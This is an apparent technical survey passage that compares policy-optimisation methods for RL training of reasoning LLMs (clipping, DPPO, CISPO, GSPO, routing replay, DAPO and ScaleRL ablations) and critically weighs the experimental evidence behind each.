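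With a threshold of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used for total variation in most of their large runs, DPPO allows the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which undercuts part of the motivation for the method. At that threshold, it is looser than clipping for nearly every token. Any gain in those runs must come mainly from allowing larger changes to unlikely tokens, since DPPO hardly restricts likely ones more than clipping does. A threshold of 0.15 blocks the fall, as does the KL version with its threshold of 0.05.

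### When two programs disagree about the same model

Ratios can differ from 1 even before any update, because the sampling and training software use different number formats and add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the result in floating-point arithmetic. When Qi and colleagues ran both programs on identical weights, the ratio fluctuated widely for unlikely tokens, while the total variation stayed stable. Clipping therefore removes some unlikely tokens because of rounding.

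*Mixture-of-experts* models make this training-inference mismatch worse. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router activates only the few with the highest scores for each token. If two experts on either side of the cut-off have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap them, and the token probabilities can jump. Ordinary training updates also change the routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, one update changed about 10% of the experts active for a given response.

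Clipping does not limit the gradient when such a jump raises the ratio of a token with a negative advantage. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the response was wrong and has an advantage of −1, the objective takes the smaller of −900 and −1.28, so the token keeps its gradient, with a weight of 900. Taking the smaller value is meant to let training reverse earlier updates, but in this case no earlier update caused the large ratio.

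The weight is correct on average, although Li and colleagues call the resulting gradient erroneous. The sampler picks this token once in a thousand draws, and $0.001 \times 900 = 0.9$ is exactly the trainer's probability. But the variance is high, because the same token contributes $0.001 \times 900^2 = 810$ to the mean squared weight. Clipping also makes the correction uneven. It keeps the very large penalty on this token, but would have removed the token's gradient if the response had been right.

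One remedy is to cap the weight. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced, maximises

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t, C)\big]\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the trainer treats the bracket as a constant when differentiating. The gradient is then $\min(\rho_t, C)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. With $C = 3$, the weight of 900 becomes 3, and no token ever loses its gradient. This is the form that Qi and colleagues tested; the variant in Fu and colleagues' comparison also has a lower limit on the weight.

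Another remedy, *routing replay*, addresses the cause by storing the experts that the old policy used for each token and activating the same ones when the trainer computes the new probability. According to Zheng and colleagues, GRPO did not converge properly on their mixture-of-experts model without it. A later version, rollout router replay, records the choices inside the sampling software, so it also removes routing differences between that software and the trainer. DeepSeek has done the same since DeepSeek-V3-0324, under the name Keep Routing, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes it as crucial for stability. Replay takes extra memory and communication, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it can limit what the model learns, because the router's new choices have no effect on the replayed tokens.

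Sampling settings cause another mismatch. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, to avoid training on very unlikely ones. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the sampler drops the last, it draws the first with probability 0.56. The trainer still computes 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.9 although the policy has not changed. DeepSeek's Keep Sampling Mask records which tokens the sampler dropped and removes them from the trainer's distribution too, which restores a ratio of 1.

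### Which updates cause collapse

Qi and colleagues tested whether the tiny learning rates used in this kind of training, typically 0.000001, are enough to keep the policy close to the one that generated its samples without any other limit. They used 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, could solve at least some of the time. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually solve all of them. Each batch had eight responses to each of 64 problems, and the trainer took four gradient steps per batch.

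The tests also varied the anchor, the probabilities against which the trainer measures change. Many systems recompute the probabilities of each sampled response with the training software and use them as the denominator of the ratio. This hides the mismatch, because both probabilities in the ratio then come from the same software.

| Limit on updates | Anchor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | collapse |
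| None, weights capped at 3 (CISPO) | – | earlier collapse |
| Ratio clipping (MiniRL) | recomputed | collapse |
| DPPO | sampler | stable, nearly all problems solved |
| DPPO, KL version | recomputed | collapse |
| Block penalised tokens that fell by 0.5 or more | sampler | stable |
| Block penalised tokens that fell by 0.8 or more | sampler | collapse |
| Block penalised tokens that fell by 0.5 or more | recomputed | collapse |

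In the failed runs, the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing until the reward collapsed. When the limit is based on recomputed probabilities, nothing keeps that gap small. Basing the limit on the sampler's probabilities also makes the extra pass through the model unnecessary. Qi and colleagues estimate that skipping this pass would cut training costs by about 25%.

The rows about penalised tokens show which updates destabilise training. At most 0.5% of updates lowered the probability of a token in a below-average response by 0.5 or more, and blocking only these was enough to keep training stable. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability can corrupt what the model has learned.

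The experiment is good evidence for limiting updates in some way, and for measuring the limit from the sampler's probabilities. It is much weaker evidence on whether the limit should use ratios or divergences. A token whose probability falls by 0.5 or more always has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so ordinary clipping would block the same updates if it computed ratios from the sampler's probabilities.

Capping the weights also made MiniRL worse. Qi and colleagues think the cap mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so weakens what the policy learns from them. They still capped the weights at 5 for every method in their large runs, including DPPO.

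### Freeing the rare tokens

A second set of experiments tests the objection to ratios more directly. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's problem set with GRPO and Clip-Higher, then removed the clipping bounds for tokens that the sampler gave a probability below 0.1. Rewards rose considerably faster. The researchers then removed one bound at a time for the same tokens.

- Without the upper bound, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster.
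- Without the lower bound, learning was much faster at first, but entropy collapsed and the reward later fell.
- Without either bound, learning was both fast and stable.

The entropy results fit Park and colleagues' finding that the two bounds have opposite effects. They also complicate DAPO's case for Clip-Higher, because the lower bound mattered more for speed. But they support DAPO's reason for keeping the lower bound tight, since removing that bound alone eventually did the damage DAPO predicted.

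Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping removed most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. Numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus" were common, and the researchers conclude that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists also contain "the", "a" and the comma. Because they rank tokens by raw count, which favours tokens that are common in the text, the lists cannot show that clipping singles out the important words.

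The larger comparison covered five setups, four with versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and one with Qwen3-8B-Base, on about 13,000 problems from DAPO's set. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished ahead of it in all five. CISPO collapsed on the mixture-of-experts base model without routing replay, and GRPO collapsed on the version already trained to reason. DPPO without replay beat the other methods with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further. Under GRPO with Clip-Higher, entropy rose too high in every setup. All methods used the sampler's probabilities as the anchor, so this comparison isolates the effect of the masking rule.

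DPPO also did better than GRPO with a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, a 4-billion-parameter model won 80.9% of length-corrected comparisons after 150 steps of DPPO and 77.1% after 150 steps of GRPO. Later checkpoints received higher scores from the reward model but did worse on the test, a sign of over-optimisation, which a trust region around the latest samples does not prevent.

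### One ratio or one verdict per response

The methods so far decide token by token. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which Zheng and colleagues developed at Alibaba, gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t\log\rho_{i,t}\Big),$$

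$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)\Big].$$

Averaging over a response keeps $s_i$ close to 1, so the bounds have to be much tighter than GRPO's. Zheng and colleagues set them 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 900 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then $s_i$ is 1.0068. If the response is wrong, every token gets that weight, whereas GRPO would give the one token a weight of 900. If the response is right, $s_i$ is over the upper bound and the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient.

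They compared GRPO and GSPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher rewards and benchmark scores with the same compute, even though only GRPO used routing replay and GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

Zheng and colleagues justify GSPO by arguing that a reward for a whole response calls for a correction of the whole response. The correct weight for that is the product of the response's ratios, but GSPO takes a root of this product. At GSPO's upper bound, a response of 10,000 tokens has a product of about 55, while GSPO gives it a weight of 1.0004. Weights this close to 1 can hardly matter, so the benefit likely comes from the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on the same kind of model by removing the weights and keeping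 the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that using a single ratio for a whole response hides what individual tokens contribute, and that tight bounds can slow learning. The first objection is weak against a method that already gives every token in a response the same advantage. Zheng and colleagues also offer a variant, GSPO-token, for when advantages differ within a response.

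In *Trust Region Masking*, Li and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the sampler's and the trainer's distributions at each token, and discard the whole response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's problems, training stayed stable with either a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence or a limit of 0.001 on the average. Limits twice as loose failed separately but worked together, since the limit on the largest divergence catches single outliers and the limit on the average catches gradual drift. In the same setting, PPO's clipping did worse than unclipped token ratios. That conflicts with Qi and colleagues' tests, where training with unclipped ratios collapsed, and neither paper explains the difference.

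Computing the divergence exactly requires the sampler's full distribution at every token, which takes about two gigabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Li and colleagues therefore suggest $\frac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2$ as a substitute. Long responses are also more likely to fail the test. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens pass, compared with 37% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues propose versions that normalise for length.

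They acknowledge that discarding responses does not restore the theoretical guarantee either. The bound applies only when the policy is within the limit everywhere, and in that case the rule removes nothing. Discarding a sample does not bring the two policies closer together, so it cannot make the bound apply. They recommend monitoring the share of responses that pass and treating a share below 70% as a warning.

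DeepSeek's *off-policy sequence masking* is narrower. It drops a response only if the advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})} > \delta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the sampling software reported. The left side equals $-\log s_i$, so this is the same test as GSPO's lower bound on penalised responses, added to GRPO's ordinary clipping. The choice to mask only below-average responses agrees with Qi and colleagues' later finding about where the damage comes from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the mask stabilised some runs that were otherwise unstable, but gives no separate measurements for this mask, Keep Routing or Keep Sampling Mask.

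### How old the samples may be

Clipping works well with moderately old samples. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* describes a test in which a 1-billion-parameter model was updated 32 times on each batch, with two seeds per method. With fresh samples, accuracy on GSM8K was 52.6%.

| Treatment of old samples | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO's clipped ratios | 53.8% | 52.1% |
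| GSPO | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Ratios ignored | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Unclipped ratios | 48.0% | 46.3% |

Correcting with unclipped ratios was no better than making no correction at all, and with one seed it was clearly worse.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates per batch of samples instead of the usual four. With samples that old, ordinary clipping removed more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. Allowing ratios from 0 to 5 restored the fast early progress, but training later collapsed.

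Before each collapse, the average ratio of tokens in below-average responses fell sharply. Tian and colleagues looked for tokens in these responses whose ratio had dropped below 0.0001. Masking only those tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the tokens *after* the first of them did. They argue that the current policy would almost never write the text leading up to these later tokens, yet GRPO still trains on them at nearly full weight if their own ratios are near 1. The exact correction would also multiply each token's weight by the product of all earlier ratios, which is tiny.

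This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding that masking single tokens was enough in their test. A token with a ratio below 0.0001 already has almost no weight, so masking it has almost no effect. Their mask also removed tokens whose probability had fallen from, say, 0.95 to 0.4, which still have substantial weight. Their samples were also only a few updates old.

The resulting method, μ-GRPO, uses the wide range of 0 to 5 and drops any below-average response that contains a token with a ratio under 0.0001. All runs had 4,096 updates. The accuracies are averages over five mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

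| | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours: GRPO with 4 / μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 / 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 / 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 / 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 / 51.3 |

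Training was 1.53 times as fast on average, because the system switched between sampling and training four times instead of 1,024. The largest time saving was on the one model that lost accuracy. M2PO, an earlier method for old samples that masks high-variance tokens, kept that model at 50.1% but took 49.7 hours. μ-GRPO also worked on programming problems, reaching 38.6% in 45.7 hours, compared with 39.3% in 98.9 hours for GRPO.

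Even with the new rule, accuracy fell when the samples became too old. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.3% with 512 updates per batch and 48.0% with 1,024, but 46.1% with 2,048 and 45.7% when all 4,096 updates used samples from the starting model. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but old samples evidently remain useful for far more than the standard four updates per batch.

### Objections to DPPO's threshold

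DPPO's mask still switches abruptly. A token just inside the threshold keeps its full gradient, and one just outside gets none, which stops the token from moving further but does not bring it back. Yao and colleagues, who include four of DPPO's authors, replace the mask with a smooth penalty. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the gradient by

$$1 - \frac{|\pi - \mu|}{\delta} \ \text{ if the update widens the gap}, \qquad 1 + \frac{|\pi - \mu|}{\delta} \ \text{ if it narrows it},$$

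where $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the two probabilities of the sampled token. With $\delta = 0.2$, a rewarded token that has risen by 0.1 gets half its gradient, and one that has risen by 0.2 gets none. At 0.3 the factor is −0.5, so the update pushes the token back down. They report more stable and efficient training across several model sizes and levels of numerical precision.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the use of one threshold for every position. In their version of the error bound, the total variation at token $t$ has a coefficient proportional to $T - t$, the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the coefficient is 999 for the first token and 10 for token 990. A uniform threshold also allows the same change at a token whether or not the text before it has already drifted. Their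 method, CPPO, therefore imposes two limits on the total variation $D_t$ at each token:

$$w_t D_t \le c, \qquad \sum_{j\le m} w_j D_j \ \le\ \delta_b\sum_{j\le m} w_j \ \text{ for every } m.$$

The weights $w_t$ decrease along the response, so the limit is stricter for early tokens. The second condition caps the average drift of each prefix at $\delta_b$, so a large change early in the response reduces how much later tokens can change.

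With the same threshold $\delta$ for single tokens, the prefix cap shrinks the error bound by a factor of $\delta_b/\delta$. The bound grows with $T(T-1)$, so it is still far too loose to certify a real run. In matched comparisons across several model sizes, CPPO had the best average score on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026. The position weights may have a drawback. The bound counts every early change as a potential error, but the model also has to change early tokens to learn a better way to start a solution.

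## What training runs show

Most of the experiments described so far changed one component and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. A change that helps alone may add nothing once another change has fixed the same problem, and a short run can favour a method that learns fast but stops improving early. Tests of whole recipes and long runs therefore provide a separate kind of evidence.

### The DAPO run

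*DAPO* started from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. Each round sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and used them for 16 updates. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed at 0.000001. The 17,000 training problems came from the web and from competition sites. A language model rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without parsing formulas. For example, one problem had the answer $11 - 2\sqrt6$. The rewritten version gives the form of that answer as $k - m\sqrt n$, and the new answer is $k + m + n = 19$.

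The test was AIME 2024, with 32 attempts at each of its 30 problems. Accuracy rose from near zero to 50%. DeepSeek's own run on the same pretrained model had reached 47% with twice as many training steps. The DAPO team added its components one at a time:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% | |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | 2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% | 3 |
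| + token-level loss | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | 8 |

The result in the first row mattered in March 2025 because DeepSeek had published its algorithm but not every training detail, and GRPO as described fell 17 points short of DeepSeek's result. DAPO closed the gap with public code and data. The score is now of historical interest. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a far larger model, gives 97.0% on the 2025 edition of the competition.

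The table is good evidence that the whole package beats plain GRPO, but it doesn't reliably show how much each component contributes. The five components can be added in 120 orders, and the gain from each depends on which ones are already there. Overlong filtering and the soft punishment both deal with responses that run into the length limit, so whichever is added first probably gets most of the credit. Dynamic sampling was added last, when the model was at its most accurate and more groups consisted entirely of correct answers, which is when replacing such groups should help most.

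The smaller gains, two points from Clip-Higher and one from the token-level loss, could also be chance. With 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.3 points. More attempts would not remove the variation between training runs or the effect of having only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. *DAPO* warns that small differences in initial conditions can grow during training into large differences in outcome, but its table has only one score per row. The comparison with DeepSeek does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because it compares whole systems with different training data.

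### Fitting a curve to each recipe

Researchers at Meta and several universities ran a much larger comparison, which took over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's GB200). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, argue that accuracy after a fixed amount of training mixes up two things, how fast a recipe learns and how far it can get. To separate them, they fit a curve to accuracy $R$ as a function of compute $C$:

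$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With these values, the model has made 93% of its total gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, compared with 80% if $B$ were 1.

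They chose this S-shaped curve because the power law commonly used for pretraining gave unrealistic ceilings. When they fitted both curves to hours 1,500 to 50,000 of their longest run, the power law predicted an eventual accuracy of 100%, while the S-curve predicted 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65% as it continued to 100,000 hours.

Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model, already tuned on worked reasoning, on the Polaris mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They treat differences in ceiling below 0.02 as noise because three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other. This is a far better test than 30 competition problems, but the ceilings are extrapolated and most variants were run only once. The three repeated runs also all used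 the most stable recipe, so the 0.02 margin is probably too small for recipes that broke down early.

### Tested alone and tested together

Khatri and colleagues first tested each design choice against a baseline close to GRPO, but without the KL penalty and with DAPO's unequal clipping bounds. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, which gave very different results from the first round.

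| Choice | Tested against the baseline | Reverted in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's clipped loss | much higher ceiling | DAPO's loss reached a similar ceiling, less efficiently than CISPO |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | little difference |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither | nearly equal | group and batch versions reached similar ceilings |
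| Averaging the loss over each prompt's tokens, each response's, or the whole batch's | highest ceiling with the average over each prompt | averaging within each response reached a similar ceiling |
| Dropping silent groups from the average | higher ceiling | similar ceiling without it |

The loss function appears decisive in the first round but not in the second. With the other fixes in place, DAPO's loss reached a ceiling within the margin of error of CISPO's. The two differed mainly in efficiency, with a $B$ of 1.77 for DAPO and 2.01 for CISPO. If both curves had the same midpoint, DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute than CISPO's to make 90% of its total gain.

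Numerical precision is a likely reason for the change. The sampling and training programs disagree most in the output layer, where the model turns its internal state into token probabilities. Using higher precision there reduces the disagreement and the spurious probability ratios that it creates, which DAPO's clipping acts on. Khatri and colleagues report that the fix helps GRPO-style and DAPO-style losses a lot. CISPO may therefore have led early on partly because it tolerated a numerical fault that the later recipe no longer had. The precision fix still helped within ScaleRL on Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters.

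The normalisation results agree with *Magistral*, which also found no significant difference. The best aggregation rule in the first round was the one printed in *DAPO*, not the whole-batch average used in common code. Khatri and colleagues also stopped training on any prompt once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling in the first round.

Other settings moved ScaleRL's ceiling by more than any of these choices did in the second round.

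| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ | Midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 16 responses per prompt, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8 responses per prompt | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 24 responses per prompt | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 32 responses per prompt | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Generation limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

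ScaleRL's runs varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the total batch fixed. Their performance ceilings follow no trend, and only the gap between 8 and 16 responses is slightly larger than the margin of error. But Cheng and colleagues found that much larger groups improved results at high compute budgets. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues tried groups of up to 2,048 and kept groups whose responses all received the same reward, whereas ScaleRL filtered those out and tried groups of at most 32.

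Larger batches and longer responses both slow training at first but raise the performance the model can eventually reach, so anyone judging by a short experiment would have rejected both. Batch size is also relevant to the dispute about entropy, because the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks.

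The version of DAPO that Khatri and colleagues ran differs from the original. It drops groups whose responses all receive the same reward but does not replace them, because refilling the batch left some processors idle. To compensate, they used a larger batch, which still held more than 768 responses after filtering. They also set the upper clipping bound to 0.26 instead of 0.28. Their comparison therefore tests DAPO's loss fairly well, but it does not test dynamic sampling, the component with the largest gain in DAPO's own table.

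### Which runs broke down

The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Single improvements delayed the instability to about 5,000 hours for DAPO's loss with the bound of 0.26, about 6,000 for the precision fix and about 7,000 for CISPO. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, with GRPO's symmetric clipping, became unstable after 6,000 hours. ScaleRL ran for 100,000 hours on the smaller model and 50,000 on Scout without becoming unstable.

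Instability usually coincided with responses being truncated at the length limit. When 10% to 15% of responses were truncated at a batch size of 768, accuracy typically fell and did not recover. In ScaleRL the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training, and on Scout it stayed below 2% throughout. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning by inserting a notice that time is up and a request for a final answer. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty like DAPO's did not improve results. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of truncated responses as a warning sign. Truncation may not cause the instability, since a policy that is already degenerating may also lose the ability to stop.

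The losses also differed in how much tuning they needed. With DAPO's loss, widening the upper clipping bound first raised the ceiling and then lowered it. With CISPO, capping the weights at 4, 5 or 8 made no significant difference. GSPO did poorly with the tight bounds that Zheng and colleagues had used and worked well with bounds about ten times as wide, but several GSPO runs still diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, and a search found no bugs. Zheng and colleagues had presented stability on mixture-of-experts models as GSPO's main strength.

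### Why CISPO was stable in one study and collapsed in another

CISPO was the most dependable loss in ScaleRL, but in Qi and colleagues' tests, training with it collapsed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Neither fresher samples nor tighter caps on the weights explain the difference. ScaleRL did not use fresher samples, since its trainer could run up to eight updates ahead of the sampler, while Qi and colleagues' small test made four updates per batch. ScaleRL's caps were also looser, at between 4 and 8, compared with 3 in the small test.

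Numerical precision is a better candidate, because the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew before each collapse that Qi and colleagues reported. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model still trained normally for 16,000 GPU-hours with CISPO when Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from ScaleRL.

The choice of problems may matter more. The small test deliberately kept training on problems that the model had almost mastered. Near the end of such a run, most mixed groups contain one or two wrong responses, which get large negative advantages. These responses consist largely of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Qi and colleagues found that large cuts in the probability of tokens in below-average responses caused the damage. ScaleRL stops training on a problem once the success rate reaches 90%, so it avoids many of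 these groups.

The models differ too. Khatri and colleagues tuned theirs on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, whereas the larger collapse happened on a base model. Scout has 16 experts per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, so rounding errors probably change the choice of experts less often in Scout. ScaleRL's learning rate was 0.0000005, half the usual value. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so neither the stable runs nor the collapses can be attributed to CISPO alone.

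### The best choice depends on the starting model

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (August 2025), Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems. For each size, they started from both the base model and the version Alibaba had already tuned. Two of DAPO's components each helped either the base models or the tuned ones, but not both.

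| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping bound | little effect on entropy, sometimes lower accuracy | slower loss of entropy, higher accuracy |
| Averaging over all tokens instead of within each response | faster learning, higher accuracy | usually slower learning, lower accuracy |

The best upper bound also varied with model size. Among values from 0.20 to 0.32, the tuned 4-billion-parameter model did best at 0.32 and the 8-billion-parameter model at 0.28. The effect on base models was weak partly because clipping affected only about 0.3% of their tokens. The published settings imply one update per batch, on samples at most slightly out of date. DAPO made 16 updates per batch, which leads to much more clipping.

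Overlong filtering clearly helped when responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, but it helped much less with a limit of 20,000. At the longer limit, more of the responses that were cut off were repetitive text that would never have ended, so few responses with good reasoning risked an unfair penalty. DAPO gained six points from filtering with a limit of 20,480 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless DAPO's larger model behaved differently.

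Liu and colleagues also report that normalising by the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch improves accuracy more steadily when rewards are on a larger scale. A change of scale alone cannot explain this, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the centred reward and the standard deviation by ten, which leaves the advantage unchanged. Either something else differed between the runs or the result is noise.

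*Lite PPO*, a method proposed for base models, normalizes rewards with the group mean and the batch standard deviation, and averages the loss over tokens. With only these two techniques, it beat both GRPO and full DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks, and on the smaller model it kept improving where the other two peaked and then collapsed. This suggests that components shouldn't be added by habit. But the settings list only one random seed, and the shaded bands in the plots show how much each run fluctuated, not how much repeated runs differ. The tuned models gained only about 2% from training, which leaves little room for one technique to beat another.

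In a smaller comparison from December 2025, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the number puzzle Countdown and then tested it on general benchmarks.

| | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
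| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO are practically tied. DAPO's 2.5-point lead on GSM8K is not much larger than the uncertainty from testing on 1,319 questions, and the experiment reports no error bars across repeated training runs. It also measures how well training on one puzzle carries over to other tasks, which is not what most people train for.

Dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and did not raise accuracy. Lian suggests that it removes a prompt's correct responses and so rewards the best of the bad ones, but DAPO's filter removes only whole groups whose responses all earn the same reward. The negative result may still hold for a small model on an easy puzzle, but it is weak evidence against DAPO's gain of eight points on a model 20 times the size.

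With GRPO, group sizes of 4 and 8 did better than 2 and differed little from each other. The KL penalty worked best with a coefficient of 0.0075 to 0.01, while DeepSeekMath's 0.04 clearly lowered accuracy.

### What developers say they use

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, from a base model that had never been trained on reasoning traces. The algorithm is recognisably GRPO. It keeps the division by the group's standard deviation, averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, and has no KL penalty. Microsoft AI describes two changes as crucial.

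The first replaces Clip-Higher's fixed bound with one that changes with entropy. The lower bound on the ratio is 0.4, and the upper bound is $2.5 + k$. After each step the trainer raises $k$ by 0.25 if entropy is below a target of 0.3 and lowers it by the same amount if entropy is above the target, keeping $k$ between 0 and 2.5. Depending on $k$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to between 0.025 and 0.05 before clipping applies, compared with 0.0128 in DAPO. Microsoft AI found that a fixed bound needed careful tuning, because entropy exploded if the bound was too high and collapsed if it was too low. An ordinary entropy bonus worked less well than the adjustable bound.

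The second change removes the gradient of any token whose ratio exceeds 50, including the penalised tokens that ordinary clipping leaves alone. Those tokens had sometimes caused enormous gradients. The penalised token in the earlier example, with a ratio of 900, would lose its gradient.

MAI-Thinking-1 also filters prompts more strictly than DAPO. The trainer first samples 16 responses and drops the prompt if fewer than 5% or more than 80% are correct. Otherwise it samples 128 and trains only on prompts with a success rate between 10% and 80%. Within that range the standard deviation lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.7, and the choice of whether to normalise hardly matters.

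Early runs still collapsed, and Microsoft AI traces this to small numerical differences between sampling and training that built up over time. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often failed because the weights were already damaged many steps earlier. The team instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on about a million responses from the failed run, then resumed reinforcement learning. Such restarts became rarer as the infrastructure improved.

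Motif Technologies' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a smaller model trained with GSPO. Preliminary runs with GRPO were unstable, though the report gives no figures. Motif Technologies set the clipping range at 0.28 to 0.40, about a thousand times as wide as the bounds in Zheng and colleagues' paper. If this range applies to GSPO's averaged ratio, clipping almost never happens. The company judged dynamic sampling too slow, so before training it selected problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts but not every time.

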